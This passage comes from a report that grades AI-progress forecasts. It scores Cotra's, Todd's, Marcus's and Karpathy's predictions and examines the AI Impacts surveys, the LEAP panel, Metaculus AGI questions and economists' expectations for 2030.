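| Solve the hardest 2026 Mathematical Olympiad problem | 80% | Done |
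| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal | 20% | Beaten "in spirit" |

A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better, and somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. For a task that Cotra gave 80%, the squared gap is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if AI does it and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. For a 20% task, these values are reversed. With ten tasks, her score is 0.04 plus 0.06 for every miss. If her probabilities are exactly right, she should expect two misses and a score of 0.16.

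Four of the tasks were debatable in August: the party, the video, the visual novel and the mathematics paper. If AI gets credit for all four, Cotra's only miss is that she underestimated AI on the paper, and she scores 0.10. If it gets credit for none, she has three misses, all overestimates of AI, and scores 0.22, barely better than answering 50% throughout. Judging each task separately could produce any score from 0.04 to 0.28.

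Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave the median AI researcher a Brier score of 0.21. Comparing scores doesn't show whether Cotra forecast better or worse than the researchers, because they answered different questions, and a score depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

Scoring the predictions early also introduces a bias, because AI's successes can be counted as soon as they happen but its failures can't be counted until 31 December. AI had nearly managed the video in August. If it completes the video, the visual novel and the paper but not the party, Cotra will finish with two misses and a score of 0.16, exactly what she should expect.

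The party is the most interesting of the ten for the internet forecast. Cotra says it "really should be super easy right now", since AI seems to have every component, but nobody has shown it happening. Fable thought it had probably happened undocumented, Sol thought it probably hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's view. She adds that an agent might manage a party if somebody spent more on set-up and computing than they would want to spend on a child's birthday. The closest public example, the park event that AI Village's agents organised in 2025, relied on a human volunteer.

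She is much surer about the wedding. Plenty of people would pay to have one organised, and she thinks she would have heard of the first wedding that AI planned from start to finish. She expects agents' poor reliability and judgment to cause serious trouble on a project of that size.

AI made faster progress in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July, and by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that a computer could check. In January, Cotra had considered AI four times as likely to organize the party as to produce a publishable proof. By the summer, AI had arguably produced the proof, but there was no known example of it organizing such a party. Proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, and finding one doesn't require waiting for other people to reply, as organizing a party does. However,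 Cotra hasn't published a controlled test of either logistics task, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after her August review.

Cotra's numerical forecasts were too low. In January she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours for software tasks. She warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She found it more convincing that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

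She isn't always too cautious. In December 2024, she made similar predictions for 2025 and overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark, but underestimated annualised AI revenue, predicting $17 billion when the actual figure was about $30.5 billion. The "again" in her title refers to earlier forecasts that were too cautious.

### Todd marks his own work

Benjamin Todd concluded that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated AI. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

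Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between that trend and the older one. The faster trend continued. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score doubles in a fixed time, it rises from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%, but someone who expects another two-point gain would forecast 12% instead of 20%.

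His worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. If mathematicians confirm the September result, its squared error will be 0.86, close to the maximum of 1. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon and on the economy. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looks on track, and he expected little visible change in the economy by now. He may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in July.

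Most of his clear underestimates concern mathematics and programming, and none of the forecasts he grades is about using websites. The abilities Ngo and Sholto Douglas forecast, ten-minute tasks and flight booking respectively, both arrived later than predicted. Underestimates in mathematics don't justify predicting an earlier date for online errands, because optimistic forecasters have more often set those dates too early.

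### Marcus and Karpathy

Sceptics make fewer dated predictions, but theirs should be judged by the same standard. Gary Marcus was most clearly wrong when he dismissed Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast as fantasy. Even if the Millennium Prize result contains an error, the computer-checked answers on Cotra's list are enough to show the idea was realistic.

In a list of predictions at the start of 2025, Marcus wrote that companies would hype agents all year but that agents would stay far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. That year's live-web tests and AI-run shops showed that he was right. This does little to support his wider view, because *AI 2027*, which disagrees completely with him about 2030, described the agents of 2025 in almost the same way.

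Marcus's most useful prediction is a bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is more than 91% sure of winning, which is consistent with the phrase "almost certain" in Brundage's essay that month. Three of the tasks are to produce prize-worthy books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, and Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of those. Marcus could therefore win even if agents were doing most office work by then.

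Other claims by Gary Marcus can't be settled. The title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gives no date or measurement. AI has improved greatly since then, but he can still cite unreliable agents as evidence of a wall.

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and that people should expect a decade of agents instead of a year of them. He had worked on OpenAI's web agents in 2017, an attempt that came too early. His AGI estimate also implies that the strong version of the internet forecast will probably fail in 2031. He gave no probability or interim milestones, so no part of his estimate has failed yet, and it can't be clearly confirmed before the mid-2030s.

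Karpathy's forecast could fail much sooner if AI speeds up AI research as much as the AI Futures forecasters expect. Some of his reasons already look weaker. He complained that agents were poor at using computers, but their OSWorld 2.0 scores rose quickly in 2026. His complaint that they can't remember what you tell them has held up better. A company could test whether that's still true by giving an agent the same job every week for three months, correcting its mistakes, and counting how many it repeats.

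## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Readers tend to follow individual forecasters they already agree with. Surveys and forecasting platforms reduce this problem by collecting answers from hundreds or thousands of people. None of the large ones includes a question about when agents will use the internet as well as people. Their questions cover AGI, under various names, and narrower milestones with deadlines within a year or two.

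### Two dates from the same researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they predate most of the agents in this report. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, says invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

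The survey's 10% response rate may not have skewed its results much, since most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the previous round. A bigger problem may be that the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues where the survey finds its participants, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

The survey's main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50%, and it need not be a date that anyone believes. If half the researchers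 were sure that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2035 and the other half were sure it never would, an average of their curves would reach 50% in 2035.

According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asks other participants when all occupations will be fully automatable. Those participants give much later dates.

| Survey round | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations |
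|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job, so the date forecast for every job should be no later than the date for every task. In the latest round of the survey, it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers aren't sure why, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of the gap.

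*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology. But the question is about when occupations become automatable, so respondents who allowed for slow adoption were answering a different question. The wording may also affect the answers, because "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" invites people to think of a judge or a nursery teacher and ask whether a machine could ever replace that person. Each respondent answers only one of the two questions, so nobody has to reconcile the two dates.

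The survey contains another contradiction. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That is 12 years after the estimate for when machines would do every task better than people, presumably including mathematics. If the September 2026 result holds up, the 2054 estimate was also about 28 years too late.

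The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions have hardly changed between rounds, so the changes in the answers are more informative. Between 2022 and 2024, the date researchers forecast for all tasks moved 17 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 66 years earlier.

Both milestones also go well beyond the internet forecast, since they include physical work. The item closest to online work in the 2023 results is narrower. The 2,778 respondents in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch, unaided, by 2028. That is mostly programming, which agents are good at, but if the job includes opening a bank account and passing the bank's identity checks, it also tests the things that were hardest for agents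 on live websites.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute also puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

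Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This resembles the strong version of the internet forecast, in which agents hold whole remote jobs, but it requires a higher standard of work and allows a higher price.

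The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts give a one-in-five chance that AGI won't arrive this century, which their often-quoted median date of 2050 leaves out. With that included, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The 2039 figure is more useful for the five-year forecast, because the chance by 2031 must be lower still.

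The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. An example with three invented forecasters shows how this can lead to errors.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

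The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median of the forecasters' individual products is 30%. If A had answered 20%, B 90% and C 50% in the second column, that median would be 48%. The product of the medians is exactly right when the forecasters who think AGI is likelier also expect it sooner. Those opinions naturally go together, so 40% is probably close.

A footnote in the institute's article gives a second definition of AGI, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The figures above follow the definition in the main text, which instead requires AI to beat a very good person in every occupation. The institute doesn't explain in the article how the two definitions relate.

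### Forecasting what a panel will say

LEAP asked for the probability that more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. The question can therefore resolve without a perfect test for AGI, but the date depends on when experts become willing to use the term, which could be before the abilities arrive or years after.

A similar design caused a mistake in LEAP's early results. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each description as the best match. The average expert expected 23% of them to choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that the expected share of panelists choosing a description isn't the same as the probability of that outcome.

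Suppose one expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both answer 23%, but the second expert sees no chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid". The institute corrected its wording after the criticism. Critics also objected that even the "slow" description was close to AGI, so experts who expected much less had no option that fitted.

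Experts on the panel disagree a great deal, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Murphy and colleagues add that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say is imminent.

A poll that defined AGI more loosely got very different results. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. In total, about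 two-thirds thought AGI was already here or expected it by 2031.

The sample is small, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The poll also came five months after LEAP's survey, and AI improved considerably in between, but experts are unlikely to have moved their dates by decades in that time. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition, since doing many tasks as well as a trained person is far easier than beating a top professional in every office job. In the poll, 52.4% of the researchers also said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of them must think it has happened or will happen within five years.

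### Metaculus and its odd tests

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts and earn points for accuracy. Its community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. About 1,800 people have entered forecasts on each of its two best-known AGI questions. They choose to take part, so they are probably more interested in AI than most people, and many presumably read the same blogs.

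The user Anthony (2020) opened the question on the first "weakly general" AI system in January 2020. An early wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

1. Reliably pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people.
2. Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the program must work out what "it" means.
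3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

None of these tests involves a website. The video game comes closest, since the system has to look at a screen and choose actions. Current models could easily do the mathematics, but hardly any company could show that its training data contained fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies also have little reason to build a chatbot that pretends to be human. The question could therefore stay open for years after systems became generally capable by any ordinary standard, because nobody had run the tests.

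The question about the first "general" AI system is harder. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria for its own market, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it and both sides can send text, images and audio. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it must also show expertise in many fields, pass difficult intelligence tests and have good robotic abilities. One robotics task is to assemble a car from instructions. An agent that could do every remote job would not meet these criteria if it couldn't control a robot arm.

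| When | Median for "weakly general" | Median for "first general" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About June 2026 | – | August 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Undated, probably later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last row comes from an undated list on Metaculus, so the current values are uncertain. The middle half of its forecasts for the weakly general system runs from September 2026 to November 2029. If the list is the most recent source, both medians have moved to much earlier dates since the summer.

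Before that, they had mostly moved later, although AI was improving all the time. This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance in 2025–26, 30% in 2027–28 and 10% in each of the next four two-year periods. The median date is around April 2028. If 2026 ends without the event, the forecaster removes the first 30% and scales up the rest. The median then moves to the start of 2030, about 20 months later, without any bad news about AI.

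Medians also move later when progress is good but slower than people had expected, or when forecasters reread the criteria and notice that they include SAT exams. Changes in the Metaculus date are therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is improving, as are changes in the dates that individual researchers and company leaders give. Several of those dates also moved later in FutureSearch's comparison.

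Metaculus forecasts have swung much more over a longer period. The Decoder reported that the median date for the first general system had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The median for the weakly general system was then 2026. That question is still unresolved near the end of 2026, so the community's date now looks slightly early. However, a median forecast gives only a 50% chance of arrival by that date, and the question's odd criteria may explain the delay as much as slow progress does.

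### The 2022 tournament

The AGI questions won't be resolved soon, and Metaculus has scheduled its question on weakly general AI to close in 2200. Whether these groups forecast AI well has to be judged from the shorter-term questions they answered.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 forecasters spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were experts. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that persuaded others.

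Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours the experts, but both groups had thought it unlikely.

Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, where it is usually right to expect little change, and they underestimated a technology whose abilities grow exponentially. The experts, who knew more about AI, also underestimated its progress, but by less.

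Superforecasters seem to have learned from such misses. In the 2026 LEAP survey, they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. They also raised their ratings more when the institute repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

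### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes

Todd was on the LEAP panel, and his review compares several of the group's forecasts with what happened.

| Question | What LEAP forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
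| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Mostly about 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasts for the two test scores were clearly too low. AI passed the expected scores a year early, and no later correction to the FrontierMath problems can explain that. The forecast for work tasks was off by less, and the outcome fell within Todd's range.

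The question about the year's longest 80% time horizon is open until the end of December. But METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still running. The panel's forecasts would come true only if AI improved very little in seven months.

These forecasts also imply how fast the panel expected AI to improve. The record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. To reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double about every seven months, which matches METR's long-run rate but is slower than the rate since 2024. The experts also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only about 1.2 doublings, so they were allowing roughly two and a half to three years per doubling. The superforecasters' date of 2028 allows about 10 to 20 months per doubling.

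At seven months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 to eight hours in early 2027. The experts therefore expected progress to slow sharply and soon. They may be right, or they may have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent. Some may also have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks, which would delay the result even if AI could do them.

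The one forecast of computer use with a known result was also too low. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review expected the best OSWorld score to rise during 2025 by about three-quarters as much as it did, a much smaller error than on mathematics. OSWorld uses copied desktops, and there is no comparable record of group forecasts for live websites.

### Where the forecasters were right

Most LEAP forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. The forecasters deserve some credit, because many people who were right about the benchmarks were tempted to predict economic upheaval as well. But an economy rarely changes much in 18 months, so anyone who predicted nothing unusual would also have been right.

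Economists expect modest effects for a few more years. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists gave, on average, a 47% chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI completes complex projects with oversight. They gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive.

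The median economist expected the share of American adults who work or look for work, now about 61.9%, to fall by 1.6% over five years. In the rapid scenario, it would fall to 59.3% by 2030, dropping below 60% for the first time in over five decades. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, adds that the fastest scenarios could raise economic growth to levels not seen since the Second World War.

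Even in the rapid scenario, economists expect most people who work now to be working in 2030. This is compatible with agents being able to do most remote jobs by then, since employers may take years to reorganise. As with the radiologists, employment figures would be a poor test of that forecast.

### Are the AGI dates too late as well?

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, programming and computer use may have made the same mistake about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

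A wrong growth rate causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. If an ability has to double six more times, someone who assumes 30 months per doubling expects that to take 15 years, while someone who assumes seven months expects it to take three and a half. A mistake about the growth rate that has little effect on a forecast for December can therefore move an AGI date by a decade.

The revisions in AI Impacts' surveys also suggest a bias, though four rounds are too few to prove one. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The forecast date for all tasks has moved earlier in every round since 2016, and anyone who noticed this in 2023 could have guessed that it would move earlier again.

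The opposing argument is that benchmarks and AGI dates measure different things. LEAP's definition requires AI to beat a very good professional in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. FrontierMath measures progress at something that suits AI unusually well. An expert could have greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath and still be right that AI will struggle for decades with some part of a social worker's job. The same forecasters were about right on jobs and growth, which depend more on the tasks where AI improves slowly. Metaculus forecasters, who expected weakly general AI in 2026, have so far overestimated progress.

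Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different forecasts. For abilities that a program can check, such as finishing a booking on a copied website, the panels have predicted dates that were too late often enough that their forecasts should probably be earlier. LEAP's 2050 date for AGI is probably also too late, given the slowdown its experts assumed. Their errors on benchmarks can't show by how much, because none of those tests measures the jobs that would delay AGI.
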